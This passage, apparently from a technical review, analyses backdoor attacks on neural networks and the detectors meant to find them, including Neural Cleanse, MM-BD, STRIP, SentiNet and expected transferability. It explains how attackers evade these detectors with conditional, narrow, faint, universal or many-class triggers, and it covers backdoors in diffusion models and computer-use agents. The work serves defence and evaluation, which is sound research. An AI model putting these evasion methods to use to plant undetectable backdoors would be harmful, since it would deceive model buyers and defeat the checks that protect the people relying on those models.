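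An attacker who controls the training can also keep the target class's margin down while raising the other classes' margins. A network trained this way passed the detection test with p = 0.34 and still had an attack success rate of 96.04%. A single pass over the training data took 642 minutes, compared with 35 minutes for an entire ordinary training run.

### A white square that works only in the rain

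*Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) uses a trigger that should have been easy to find, because it is always a small, opaque white square in the bottom left corner. The version published at the computer-security conference CCS in 2024 reports that the trigger got past eleven defences, including *Neural Cleanse*, *ABS* and MM-BD.

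The square activates the backdoor only when the image also has some ordinary feature that is irrelevant to its class. This feature was simulated rain for traffic signs and a smile, an open mouth or a pair of glasses for faces, depending on the network. In a test where the attackers could alter only the training data, a traffic-sign network assigned 98.9% of rainy signs with the square to the target class, but only 1.1% of signs with the square and no rain.

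The failed assumption is that *every* image of an affected class activates the backdoor once it carries the trigger. All-to-one and source-specific backdoors both satisfy it.

*Neural Cleanse* relies on the inequality δ(t) ≤ |T|, which holds only if the trigger sends all images to the target class. Suppose one in ten of the defender's images shows rain. The square then sends about 11% of them to the target class, but a solution must send more than 99%, so the square's small size no longer limits δ(t). Ma and colleagues trained 20 such networks on traffic signs and faces and ran *Neural Cleanse* 20 times on each. It never flagged one, and the average anomaly index was between 1.55 and 1.72.

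MM-BD detected seven of the first ten traffic-sign networks. The three it missed had a somewhat lower attack success rate, around 92%, so Ma and colleagues trained ten more with the rate held near 90%, and MM-BD missed all ten.

They attribute the failures in general to the defences' reliance on statistics for whole classes. This explanation fits MM-BD poorly, because it uses no images from any class. The lower success rate can't be the whole cause, since MM-BD had caught 83% to 100% of CIFAR-10 networks with one-pixel triggers that worked about 91% of the time. A likelier reason is that the training data also include correctly labelled images with the square, so the square alone is weak evidence for the target class and training inflates that class's margin less.

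Ma and colleagues did not test UNICORN or FeatureRE. Both defences search for a trigger that works whatever else is in the picture, and a square that works only in rain is not such a trigger. They might still succeed if the image change they learn adds something like rain along with the square. Requiring rain also limits the attacker, because the backdoor does not work on a dry day, but a condition such as smiling would limit the attacker very little.

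### Orthogonality and linearity

A trigger's appearance does not reliably predict which defences will find it. *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 defences on 14 attacks and found that every defence failed on at least one attack. All of them handled the simple patch. The methods that inspect a trained model all missed a sine-wave trigger, while the other types of defence handled it.

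Their explanation starts from the order in which a network learns. On CIFAR-10 it learned the backdoor within about ten passes over the data and improved on the ordinary task for much longer. They therefore treat training as two tasks in sequence. Write θ_b for the weights once the network has learned the backdoor, θ_c for the weights after it has also learned the clean task, and x_b for a triggered image. If the weights change only a little, then

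f(x_b, θ_c) ≈ f(x_b, θ_b) + ∇f(x_b, θ_b)·(θ_c − θ_b)

The gradient ∇f shows which changes in the weights would affect the output on the triggered image. Orthogonality means that this gradient is perpendicular to the change that clean training makes. The last term is then zero, and the backdoor survives the clean training untouched. (In FeatureRE, orthogonality is a property of activations. Here it is a property of weight changes.)

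Linearity means that the network's output on triggered images is a nearly linear function of the input, so a flat boundary separates backdoor behaviour from normal behaviour. Zhang and colleagues predict that defences will be weak against backdoors that score low on either property, and their experiments support this. For example, giving triggered images different target labels made patch backdoors less orthogonal, and a defence that retrains the network was then less effective at removing them. Five of the six factors they varied led to failures of existing defences.

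The theory is less exact than its equations, because Zhang and colleagues count an angle of about 70 degrees as orthogonal. The angle for a patch backdoor was 72 degrees early in training and 79 later. The cosine of 70 degrees is 0.34, so the term that should vanish may be far from zero. Two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions would be almost exactly 90 degrees apart. The analysis is of little direct use to buyers, because measuring either property requires triggered images. It is more useful to researchers, who can choose test attacks that score low on these properties.

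### When the gradient leads to the trigger

Even a search that uses the right description of a trigger still has to find the trigger. Methods based on trigger inversion won nine of 11 rounds of the TrojAI competition, in which teams tried to pick out backdoored models. In *Gradient Shaping* (presented at the security conference NDSS in 2024), Zhu, Tang and colleagues investigated why these methods work so well.

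Zhu and colleagues argue that current backdoors tolerate inexact triggers. A network that has learned to respond to a white square also responds to a slightly grey or noisy one. They measure this tolerance with the trigger effective radius, which is the smallest change to the trigger's pixels that stops the network choosing the target class, averaged over many triggered images.

A large radius helps gradient descent, which changes a candidate trigger in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss most. Around a tolerant trigger, the loss slopes down over a wide area, so the search can reach the trigger from many starting points. A search that moves 5 units at a time will land inside a low-loss region 20 units wide, but it will probably step over one that is only 1 unit wide. Much smaller steps would be slow and more likely to end in an unrelated local minimum. If a trigger worked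 only when copied perfectly, there would be no slope to follow.

Zhu and colleagues compared ten attacks on CIFAR-10, with ten clean and ten backdoored networks for each. *Neural Cleanse* generally found backdoors more easily when their radius was larger, and the radius accounted for about 60% of the variation in its performance (r² = 0.60). This estimate is rough because it is based on only ten attacks, and other factors could explain the rest of the variation.

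Zhu and colleagues showed that an attacker can give a backdoor a small radius, so that the network responds only to a nearly exact copy of the trigger, using poisoned data alone and without weakening the attack. Backdoors made this way evaded Neural Cleanse, TABOR, K-arm and another inversion method. This is a more practical threat than the attacks that evade FeatureRE or MM-BD, because those require the attacker to control the training.

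UNICORN and FeatureRE also follow gradients, so narrow triggers should be hard for them to find too. MM-BD should have slightly less difficulty, because it needs to find only a large margin and not the trigger itself. Narrow triggers probably suit digital attacks best. A sticker on a real road sign looks different as the light, distance and camera angle change, so a backdoor that responds only to an exact copy would often fail to activate.

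### Inversion in 2025

*A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) applies inversion to diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise in many steps. A trigger in the input makes a backdoored model produce an image the attacker chose. The method, PureDiffusion, searches for the trigger using the shifts it causes at several of these steps, then examines both the recovered trigger and the images it produces. This gives the search more evidence than a single classification would, but it still relies on the trigger having a consistent effect. The method is not aimed at narrow triggers or at triggers that need a second feature. An attacker can also use the framework to strengthen an attack.

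*REFINE* (2025) avoids trigger inversion, arguing that defences which reconstruct the trigger and remove it from incoming images have intrinsic limitations. It instead uses model reprogramming, which adapts a fixed model by changing its inputs and how the user interprets its outputs. Such a defence doesn't have to find the trigger, so the attacker gains less by making it hard to find. But it aims to neutralise a backdoor rather than detect one, so a customer who suspects a supplier would still have no evidence against them.

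## Classifiers with two classes or with thousands

*Neural Cleanse* finds an infected class by comparing its recovered mask with the masks of the other classes, so it needs enough other classes, most of them clean. Many classifiers, such as a medical test that reports a disease as present or absent, have only two classes. Others have thousands, and searching all of them can take days. An attacker can also infect so many classes that an infected one no longer stands out.

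### Two masks and no outlier

Suppose the search on a two-class network returns masks with sums a and b, where a is the smaller. The median is halfway between them, so both lie (b − a)/2 from it. The MAD is the median of these two equal distances, which is again (b − a)/2. For both classes,

anomaly index = [(b − a)/2] / [1.4826 × (b − a)/2] = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67

With two classes, the mask sums cancel out of the index, so a network with mask sums of 3 and 300 gets the same index as one with 149 and 151, and neither can reach the threshold of 2. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because any value below 0.67 would flag every two-class network, including clean ones. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) reports a milder version of this trade-off in classifiers with more classes, where a lower threshold caused too many false alarms on clean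 networks.

With three classes the index can reach 2, but it is very unstable. The median is the middle mask and the MAD is the smaller of the gaps on either side of it, so the index depends heavily on how close the two larger masks are to each other.

| Smallest mask | Middle mask | Largest mask | MAD | Index of smallest mask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 190 | 80 | 0.67 | passes |
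| 20 | 100 | 130 | 30 | 1.80 | passes |
| 20 | 100 | 125 | 25 | 2.16 | flagged |
| 20 | 100 | 102 | 2 | 26.98 | flagged |
| 90 | 100 | 102 | 2 | 3.37 | flagged |

In the first four rows the infected class has the same mask, and only the largest mask changes. The last row could easily come from a clean network. If a clean network's three mask sums were independent draws from one normal distribution, the defence would flag the smallest about 23% of the time. The rate would be about 7% if the defender knew the true median and spread instead of estimating them from three numbers.

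Five classes are still too few for the MAD test. In *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) drew ten five-class tasks from CIFAR-10. For each task, they trained one clean network, one with a single backdoor and one with two backdoors. They searched for the smallest pattern that moved images into each class, then applied the MAD test with its usual threshold of 2. The test detected six of the ten networks with one backdoor and two of the ten with two, and wrongly flagged three of the ten clean networks. Their search differed from the one in *Neural Cleanse*, but the outlier test was the same.

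Other detectors have the same weakness. *AEVA*, the label-only method from Guo and colleagues, also applies the MAD test to one score per class, so with two classes its result is also always 0.67. MM-BD would have to estimate a distribution from a single margin when there are only two classes.

### Judging each class alone

A defender could skip the comparison and set a fixed limit on mask size. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, mask size separated infected from clean classes fairly well within any one dataset, but the right limit differed between datasets. Images of 96 by 96 pixels gave larger masks than images of 32 by 32. To set the limit, the defender would need clean networks trained for the same task, and a defender who had one could use that instead of the suspect network.

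Their alternative, expected transferability, measures how often a small change that makes the network misclassify one image also makes it misclassify another. Its threshold is the same for every task.

Take an image x from class i of a two-class network, and find the smallest change that makes the network assign x to the other class. Because no practical search finds the exact minimum, the definition admits any successful change whose size is within a small margin ε of it. Another image y from class i belongs to the transferable set T(x) if at least one of these changes also moves y into the other class. For two images X and Y drawn at random from class i,

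ET = P(Y is in T(X))

A high value for class i suggests that the other class is the target of a backdoor.

The threshold is 1/2, for a reason that starts with simple counting. For any pair of images, the changes may transfer in both directions, in one direction or in neither. Adding the probabilities of the two directions counts the pairs that transfer both ways twice and the pairs that transfer neither way not at all:

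P(Y is in T(X)) + P(X is in T(Y)) = 1 + P(both) − P(neither)

X and Y are interchangeable, so the two terms on the left are equal, and

ET = 1/2 + [P(both) − P(neither)]/2

The statistic exceeds 1/2 exactly when transfer in both directions is more common than transfer in neither. In a clean network, a minimal change for one image usually fails on another, and a change that works on many images has to be larger. Transfer in both directions also requires a single change that is close to the minimum for both images, so their minimum changes must be almost equal in size. The probability that they are this close falls to zero as ε does.

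In a backdoored network, the trigger is a small change that moves every image into the target class. A search for such a change, starting from either of two images, is likely to find the trigger or something close to it, which will then work on the other image too.

Xiang and colleagues also prove the limit of 1/2 for a simplified clean classifier, in which a vector c represents each image. The smallest change for c also moves a second image c′ exactly when

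c′·(c′ − c) ≤ 0

Transfer in the other direction requires c·(c − c′) ≤ 0. Adding the two conditions gives |c − c′|² ≤ 0, which is possible only if the images are identical. A change can therefore transfer between two different images in at most one direction, so ET can't exceed 1/2. This bound isn't guaranteed for real networks, but in six clean ones, the smallest change that moved two images at once was usually larger than the change either image needed alone.

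For an attacked classifier, they prove that ET equals 1 if the trigger always works and its size is at most ε. This covers only very faint triggers, because the argument for clean networks needs ε to be small. More generally, the trigger has to be close to the smallest change that alters an image's class. If it is large, the search will find ordinary image-specific changes instead, and these rarely transfer to other images. ET doesn't need many classes, but it still assumes a small trigger.

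The procedure for testing one suspected target class is:

1. Take 20 clean images from the other class.
2. For one of them, start from a random point and search for a small change that moves it into the suspected class.
3. Apply the change to the other 19 images and record which of them also move.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until four searches in a row add no new image to the record. The score is the share of the 19 images recorded.
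5. Do the same for all 20 images and average their scores. Flag the suspected class if the average is above 1/2.

The defender then swaps the two classes and starts again. With more than two classes, the defender treats all classes except the suspected one as a single class. In step 2, the defender can search for a mask and colours, as in *Neural Cleanse*, or for a pattern that slightly brightens some pixels.

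### How well it works on two classes

Xiang and colleagues made 145 two-class tasks from six image datasets, using all 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10 and 20 tasks from each of the other five datasets. They trained clean and backdoored networks and applied the threshold of 1/2 to all of them. In many of the backdoored networks, both classes were targets, each with its own trigger, and a detection counted only if the defence identified both targets.

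| Dataset | Added patterns detected | Clean networks passed, pattern search | Patches detected | Clean networks passed, mask search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 39 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| STL-10 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| TinyImageNet | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | not tested | 18 of 20 |
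| MNIST | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | not tested | 19 of 20 |

The search for added patterns raised no false alarms, while the search for masks raised 14 on the 145 clean networks. A buyer who doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect would run both searches, so roughly one clean network in ten would look infected. Xiang and colleagues suspect that some classes have a common feature that fits into a small patch and works like a natural trigger, but they did not confirm this. For one undetected backdoor, the recovered pattern did not resemble the real trigger.

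These are good results for a setting in which the MAD test can't work, but the conditions suited the method, since none of the patches covered more than about 1% of the image. The method needs little data. With five clean images per class, it was still fairly accurate on added patterns in CIFAR-10, and with two it caught about 80% of the backdoors, with false alarms on fewer than 10% of the clean networks.

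On the ten five-class tasks, expected transferability classified all 30 networks correctly. An earlier detector from the same team, which assumes a single target class, detected all ten networks with one backdoor and none of those with two. Scoring each class separately therefore also helps when several classes are infected, because one infected class can't distort another's score.

The drawback is that, in the worst case, the number of computations grows with the cube of the number of classes, because more classes mean more suspected targets to test, more images to start from and more images on which to try each change. In practice the searches stop well before that limit, and Xiang and colleagues limited the computation for CIFAR-100's 100 classes by using one image per class. A two-class network took only a few minutes.

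### The cost of a thousand classes

*Neural Cleanse* needs one search per class. Wang and colleagues ran it on a network that recognises 1,283 faces, where each search took 14.6 seconds and all of them took 5.2 hours on an Nvidia Titan X graphics card. They report that more complex models, such as the 2,622-class face networks from the Trojan Attack, could take up to 17 days, or about nine minutes per class. Newer hardware is much faster, but the running time still rises in proportion to the number of classes.

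Each search finds roughly the right mask in its first few steps and spends the rest refining it, so they shortened most of the searches. They ran all 1,283 briefly and ranked the classes by mask size, stopping once the list of the 100 smallest was fairly stable. They then completed the searches for those 100 classes and for another 100 chosen at random, which showed how large a typical clean mask was. This took 1.3 hours. The anomaly index of the infected class was 3.92, compared with 3.91 after the full search, and the number of clean classes wrongly flagged fell from 23 to nine.

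To find a source-specific backdoor, the defender has to test every pair of source and target classes, which multiplies the work by roughly the number of classes. With 1,283 classes, there are about 1.6 million pairs, which would take 278 days to test at 14.6 seconds each. Wang and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer search could reduce the multiplier to the logarithm of the number of classes, bringing the total down to two or three days. They did not test the idea, and it may not work for a trigger that affects only one source class, because no small change would then send inputs from a whole group of classes to the target.

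*UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) tests every pair of classes, despite the computation this takes, to detect backdoors in which one trigger sends different source classes to different targets, such as the all-to-all backdoor that turns each digit *i* into *i* + 1. Mask size alone is an unreliable sign of these backdoors, because even a clean network may have a few pairs of classes, such as two similar animals, where a small change to the input makes it mistake one for the other.

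UMD therefore checks whether the pairs share a trigger. It recovers a trigger for one pair, say 3 to 4, and measures how often the same trigger makes the classifier label a 7 as an 8. Pairs that belong to the same backdoor should score highly on each other's triggers. UMD groups such pairs, then tests whether their triggers are unusually small. Its average accuracy was 17% higher than the best earlier detectors' on CIFAR-10, 4% higher on traffic signs and 8% higher on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

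None of these datasets has more than 43 classes. With ten classes, the method makes 8,010 comparisons between 90 pairs of classes. With the thousand classes in ImageNet, it would make almost a trillion comparisons between 999,000 pairs, so it can't scale that far without a shortcut of its own.

### When many classes are infected

Adding classes helps the outlier test only if most of them are clean. Wang and colleagues state this assumption and argue that an attacker is unlikely to risk detection by putting many backdoors in one network. They tested the assumption by backdooring networks with several triggers, each with a different colour pattern and its own target class.

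| Network | Classes | Most infected classes *Neural Cleanse* could detect | Share of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 3 | 30.0% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 8 | 18.6% |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 24 | 36.9% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 375 | 29.2% |

Detection can fail before half of the classes are infected. The median still falls among the clean classes, but the infected ones increase the MAD. In the earlier seven-class example, the mask sums were 15, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130, and the smallest had an index of 2.87. If the attacker also infects the next two classes and reduces their mask sums to 15, the median is still 100. The distances from it are now 85, 85, 85, 0, 10, 20 and 30, so the MAD rises from 20 to 30. The index of each infected class falls to 1.91, and the network passes with only three of its seven classes infected.

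When the outlier test failed on traffic signs, the search still recovered the right triggers, and the infected classes had smaller masks than the clean ones. A person could have recognised the triggers by looking at them. Wang and colleagues also used the recovered triggers to retrain a traffic-sign network in which all 43 classes were infected, and the average attack success rate fell to 2.83%. A buyer could do the same without first deciding whether the network has a backdoor. In their tests, repairing classes that *Neural Cleanse* had flagged by mistake lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

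An attacker can also use several triggers for one class. Wang and colleagues tested nine triggers with the same target class, each a white square in a different place on traffic signs. One round of detection and repair found and removed only one trigger, but three rounds brought the attack success rate of all nine below 5%.

The hope was that a network's limited capacity would discourage attackers from infecting many classes, but the networks for digits, traffic signs and the 65 faces in PubFig could learn a trigger for every class without losing accuracy. In the YouTube Face network, however, the attack's average success rate dropped noticeably once more than 200 classes were infected.

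### Backdoors that reach every class

The amount of poisoned data required also seemed to limit attackers. An ordinary backdoor needs hundreds of poisoned images for its target class. At that rate, an attacker targeting all 1,000 ImageNet classes would have to alter more than 10% of the training set.

Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, avoided this by making the triggers for similar classes resemble each other. They used a publicly available image classifier to find the 30 features that best distinguish the classes. They gave each class a 30-bit code, with a 1 for every feature on which the class scored above average. The trigger displays the code as a grid of black and white squares covering 3.8% of the image. The triggers for two breeds of dog might share most of their squares, so a doctored image for one breed also helps the network learn the trigger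 for the other.

With 2,000 doctored images (two per class, or 0.16% of the training set), the trigger sent images to the chosen class 80.1% of the time on average. Random patches with no shared structure worked 0.1% of the time. With 8,000 doctored images, the random patches worked 100% of the time and the trigger 95.7%, because 30 bits were too few to give every class a distinct code. The abstract mentions control of models with up to 6,000 classes, but the average success rate with 6,000 classes was only 47.31%.

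*FFCBA* (2025) describes a clean-label attack that also targets every class, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong.

The grid is easy to see, so Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced it with faint noise in *IU* ("Imperceptible Universal"). They linked similar classes in a graph and trained a neural network on that graph to produce one noise pattern per class, so that related classes received related patterns. A typical pixel changed by about 8 brightness levels out of 255, compared with about 28 for the blended version of the earlier attack.

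With two doctored images per class, the noise worked 72.0% of the time on ImageNet, and the network's accuracy on clean images was about 70%, the same as a clean network's. (The abstract gives up to 91.3% next to this poisoning rate, but the detailed results don't support that figure.) Lin and colleagues compare their 72.0% with 0.4% for the blended version. The black-and-white grid had already reached 80.1% with as little data, so the newer attack hides the trigger better but doesn't need fewer images. It transferred poorly to a vision transformer, where it worked only 5.1% of the time with two doctored images per class and 75.4% with eight.

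Two detectors that inspect a trained model failed to flag the backdoored networks. MM-BD returned p-values between 0.075 and 0.129, above its threshold of 0.05, as expected from its weakness against all-to-all backdoors. BARBIE, a 2025 detector based on how well a network separates classes internally, counted two to four violations but needed five to raise an alarm. Several of these results were close to the thresholds, so slightly stricter thresholds might have caught some of the networks, though with more false alarms.

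Lin and colleagues did not test *Neural Cleanse*, but its outlier test would have no clean class to compare against. Expected transferability avoids this problem in principle, but would take a great deal of computation with a thousand classes. Repairing every class might still work if the mask search could recover faint noise. Lin and colleagues tried three repair methods, which retrain the network on clean images or remove some of its neurons, and all three left the attack's success rate at 65% or higher.

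### Images with several labels

All these methods assume that an image belongs to exactly one class. A chest X-ray can show several diseases at once, so a network that classifies X-rays gives a separate yes or no for each disease. Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, put a backdoor in such a network using 112,120 X-rays labelled for 14 diseases. They stamped a black square on 40% of the training images and relabelled those images with only the target disease. They suggest that someone might do this to support false insurance claims or influence a drug's approval.

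With a 3-by-3-pixel square in the centre of the image, the network reported the target disease with at least 60% confidence in more than 99% of patients who did not have it. This figure overstates the trigger's effect, because the rate for a control on clean data peaked at 57% during training. At a threshold of 90% confidence, the control peaked at 27%, while the trigger's success rate ranged from 67% to almost 100% during training. The network's performance on clean X-rays hardly changed.

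Nwadike and colleagues say that existing defences can't be extended to this setting because they all assume exclusive classes. That looks too strong, since a defender could search for the smallest mask that makes the classifier predict each disease, and compare the 14 results. Nwadike and colleagues also say that most defences fail if more than one class is infected. That is too strong for *Neural Cleanse*, which coped with 24 infected classes in PubFig.

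Such a search would miss a trigger that only hides diseases, so the defender would also have to look for masks that switch each disease off, making 28 masks to compare. The trigger in this experiment switches one disease on and the other 13 off, so it would make 14 of the 28 masks small. With half the masks affected, the median would no longer represent the clean ones, and a single backdoor would defeat the outlier test. Expected transferability seems better suited because it can treat each disease as its own two-class problem, but Xiang and colleagues tested it only on mutually exclusive classes.

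## STRIP and transparent triggers

STRIP, the 2019 detector, examines each incoming image instead of the model. It doesn't compare classes, so it does not need most of them to be clean. Gao and colleagues put ten backdoors into one CIFAR-10 network, each with its own trigger and target class, which would leave the outlier test in *Neural Cleanse* with no clean class for comparison. When set to block 0.5% of clean images, STRIP let through at most 0.1% of the triggered images for any target. STRIP doesn't need access to the weights or a small trigger, but it does need a strong trigger, so a transparent one is an obvious way to attack it.

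### Blending an image to test it

Suppose a digit classifier has a backdoor that sends any image with a white square to class 7. If a defender blends a clean 8 with pictures of a 5, a 3 and a 0, the classifier's answer changes from one blend to the next. If the 8 carries the square, the answer is 7 every time. STRIP turns this difference into a test:

1. Make N copies of the incoming image and blend each with a different clean image, drawn at random from a set the defender holds.
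2. Run the copies through the network and record the probabilities it gives to each class.
3. Compute the entropy of each copy's probabilities and take the average.
4. Block the image if the average is at or below a threshold.

Write y(n, i) for the probability that the network gives to class i on copy n. The average entropy is

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ y(n, i)·log₂ y(n, i)

Entropy measures how uncertain the network's prediction is. It is 0 bits when one class gets all the probability and 1 bit when two classes share it equally. Its maximum is log₂ of the number of classes, which is 3.32 bits for ten classes.

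Gao and colleagues describe H as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula doesn't measure whether the copies get the same label. A network that labelled three copies 5, 3 and 0 with complete confidence would score 0, the same as one that labelled all three 7 with complete confidence. The method works because blending usually makes a network's predictions uncertain when there is no trigger. On CIFAR-10, the average entropy of clean images was 0.97 bits in one network and 1.11 in another, close to the 1 bit that an even split between two classes would give.

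The entropy gap between clean and triggered images would probably be smaller in a network with only two classes. Half of the blends would combine two images of the same class, which the network should classify with little uncertainty. If those blends had entropy near 0 and the rest near 1 bit, clean images would average about 0.5 bits, compared with 0.9 for ten classes under the same assumptions. Gao and colleagues did not test any network with fewer than ten classes.

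To set the threshold, the defender runs clean images through the same procedure, fits a normal distribution to their entropies and picks a false rejection rate. For the CIFAR-10 network whose clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97, the standard deviation was 0.30. In a normal distribution, 1% of values fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the threshold for blocking 1% of clean images is about 0.27 bits, close to the 0.28 that Gao and colleagues used.

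The normal distribution is only an approximation, because entropy can't be negative. On handwritten digits, the mean entropy of clean images was 0.196 bits, and a false rejection rate of 0.05% would have required a threshold below zero, which would reject no images. Digits also gave the weakest result in the main tests. Gao and colleagues write that blocking 1% of clean images always kept false acceptances under 1%, but they report 1.85% for the small square trigger on digits.

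### The trigger has to dominate

STRIP assumes that the trigger still controls the prediction after another image is laid over it. When this holds, STRIP detects triggered images very well. For one opaque trigger on CIFAR-10, every triggered image had an entropy of at most 0.00000001 bits, while clean images all had at least 0.029 bits. *STEP* (2026) applies the same idea to sound and reports near-perfect detection in a speaker-recognition network when the trigger was a tone or a natural sound added to the recording.

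A trigger that stops working when blended with another image will get past STRIP, however visible it is. The narrow triggers of Zhu and colleagues work only when copied almost exactly, and blending changes a trigger's pixels a great deal, so they should get past STRIP too.

### From 50% to 90% transparency

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on faint triggers using CIFAR-10, an eight-layer network and one small pattern. They trained a separate network for each of five transparency levels and set each detection threshold so that STRIP would block 0.5% of clean images.

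| Transparency | Attack success rate | Lowest entropy, clean images | Highest entropy, triggered images | Threshold | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0.0235 | below 0.0001 | 0.1001 | 0% |
| 60% | 100% | 0.0314 | below 0.0001 | 0.1459 | 0% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.0323 | 0.0167 | 0.1546 | 0% |
| 80% | 100% | 0.0040 | 0.0172 | 0.1526 | 0% |
| 90% | 99.93% | 0.0647 | 0.6218 | 0.2247 | 0.10% |

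STRIP caught every triggered image until the trigger was almost invisible, and then it missed one in a thousand. The entropy ranges of clean and triggered images already overlapped at 80% transparency, and at 90% at least one triggered image had an entropy nearly three times the detection threshold. Gao and colleagues say that an attacker who lowers the chance of detection sacrifices attack success, but the loss in the table is 0.07 percentage points, which is too small to be a deterrent.

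They also laid the Hello Kitty cartoon over the whole image at 70% transparency, and the attack worked 99.98% of the time. The highest entropy of a triggered image was 0.0024 bits, just under the lowest for a clean image, 0.0035 bits. Gao and colleagues report 0% false acceptances and 0% false rejections. A real defender could not expect 0% false rejections, because the threshold would have to fall between those two values, and finding them requires triggered images. The 0% false acceptance rate is more realistic, since a threshold that blocks 0.5% of clean images would probably be far above 0.0024 bits.

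These tests show that a trigger can dominate a blended image even when it is hard for a person to see, but not that faint triggers generally do. A network trained on a pattern at 90% transparency has to learn to respond to a tenth of the pattern's full strength. How much of that response remains after blending will depend on the pattern, the dataset and the network, none of which the transparency test varied.

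STRIP did worse in other tests of faint triggers. In *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021) used triggers at different intensities, which appear to be mask values. STRIP caught 96.32% of images with a small square at intensity 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 73.95% with a square at 0.2 on traffic signs. With four thin bars at 0.15 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, it caught 63.40%. It also blocked between 10% and 33% of clean images, and would have caught fewer triggered images at a lower false rejection rate.

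The order fits Xue and colleagues' explanation that fainter triggers get lost when STRIP blends images. But they tested each intensity on a different dataset and network, so faintness is only one possible cause. They were also promoting a rival method and had written their own version of STRIP. Some of the drop must have another cause, because their version did worse than the original even at 50% transparency on CIFAR-10. It missed 3.68% of triggered images while blocking 10% of clean ones, whereas the original missed none while blocking 0.5%.

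In *NCCR* (2025), STRIP's detection score on CIFAR-10 was 0.99 for an opaque patch and 0.74 for a blended trigger. On traffic signs, the scores were 0.98 and 0.71. STRIP scored between 0.63 and 0.68 on sine-wave and reflection triggers, which also spread across the image. So its perfect result on the Hello Kitty trigger doesn't hold for every full-image trigger.

In *IDEA*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) adapted STRIP to agents that read a screenshot and operate a computer. It detected 93.7% of triggered steps when an icon in the corner of the screen made the agent click a fixed point, but at most 16.9% for four other backdoors. One of these used an icon tiled over the whole screen at 85% transparency. Another used the same corner icon as the successful case but made the agent type text instead of clicking. Transparency therefore can't explain all four low rates, and the adapted test must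 also depend on what the backdoor makes the agent do.

### A faint overlay with a large mask

Making a trigger more transparent makes it harder for STRIP to detect, because the trigger is weaker, but easier for *Neural Cleanse*, because the sum of its mask is lower. On traffic signs, *Neural Cleanse* could detect opaque squares with a mask sum of up to about 196. A full-frame overlay on a 32 by 32 image is just over that limit at 80% transparency, with a sum of 204.8. STRIP caught the Hello Kitty trigger at 70% transparency, where its sum of 307.2 is well over the limit for *Neural Cleanse*.

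The overlay's mask sum falls below 196 once its transparency passes about 81%. The attacker needs a stronger overlay to evade a small-mask search but a weaker one to evade STRIP's blending test. The two published experiments leave hardly any room between these limits, because STRIP missed nothing up to 80% transparency. A defender who can run both methods should therefore benefit somewhat. Relying on the exact numbers would be rash, because the STRIP test used a small pattern on CIFAR-10, while the limit for *Neural Cleanse* comes from opaque squares on traffic signs.

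The search in *Neural Cleanse* may also find a trigger smaller than the attacker's overlay. A network trained on a faint cartoon might respond to a tenth of the cartoon at full opacity, which would have a sum of 102.4. Chen and colleagues' face network gives some reason to expect this, because it learned from faint sunglasses and then responded to opaque ones. If such a fragment works on nearly every image, the size test could flag the backdoor even though the overlay itself is too large to be flagged.

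### Cutting out the trigger

*SentiNet* (2018) describes another detector for incoming images, designed for attacks confined to one part of the image. The detector computes a saliency map, which scores each part of an image by its influence on the network's decision. It then cuts out the most influential region and pastes it onto clean images. If the region contains a trigger, the network's prediction should change for most of those images.

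A large region cut from an ordinary picture can also change the network's answer when pasted onto another picture, because it covers what was there. SentiNet therefore pastes noise over the same area as a control. If the network stays confident with the noise in place but changes its answer with the cut-out region, the region is suspicious.

SentiNet works only if the trigger is compact and stands out in the saliency map. If the region covers most of the picture, the noise does too, and the network's confidence drops. SentiNet then cannot distinguish a change caused by the trigger from one caused by covering the picture. Transparency also makes detection harder, because a region cut out with a faint overlay consists mostly of the original picture. In SentiNet's own tests, large patches escaped detection when they were more transparent.

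*MISA* (Kiourti, Li and colleagues, 2021) measured how much a similar method depends on compact triggers. MISA scores how much each pixel contributed to the decision, extracts the pixels with unusually high scores and pastes them onto 100 clean images. It flags the input if more than half of those images change to the same class. Using pixels alone, MISA caught 94% of images with 3 by 3 triggers, 74% with 8 by 8 triggers and 68% with triggers made of single pixels scattered over the image. It caught 0.34% of images with Instagram filters and none with smooth patterns spread over the whole image.

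Scoring the features inside the network instead of the pixels raised the last two figures to 94% and 99%. A filter evidently leaves a distinct trace in some internal layer even when no part of the picture stands out. This version of MISA needs access to the model's weights. SentiNet does too if, as Kiourti and colleagues say, it uses the saliency method Grad-CAM, which relies on internal activations and gradients. Gao and colleagues list SentiNet as a black-box method, which seems to be a mistake.

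### Where the entropy gap closes

Kiourti and colleagues also ran STRIP on more than 400 backdoored networks, with its threshold set to block 1% of clean images. Most networks had a fixed trigger, which could be a patch, scattered pixels, noise, a smooth pattern or a filter. The rest had dynamic triggers, whose pattern and position vary between images. The table gives the average share of triggered images each method caught and the share of clean images it blocked.

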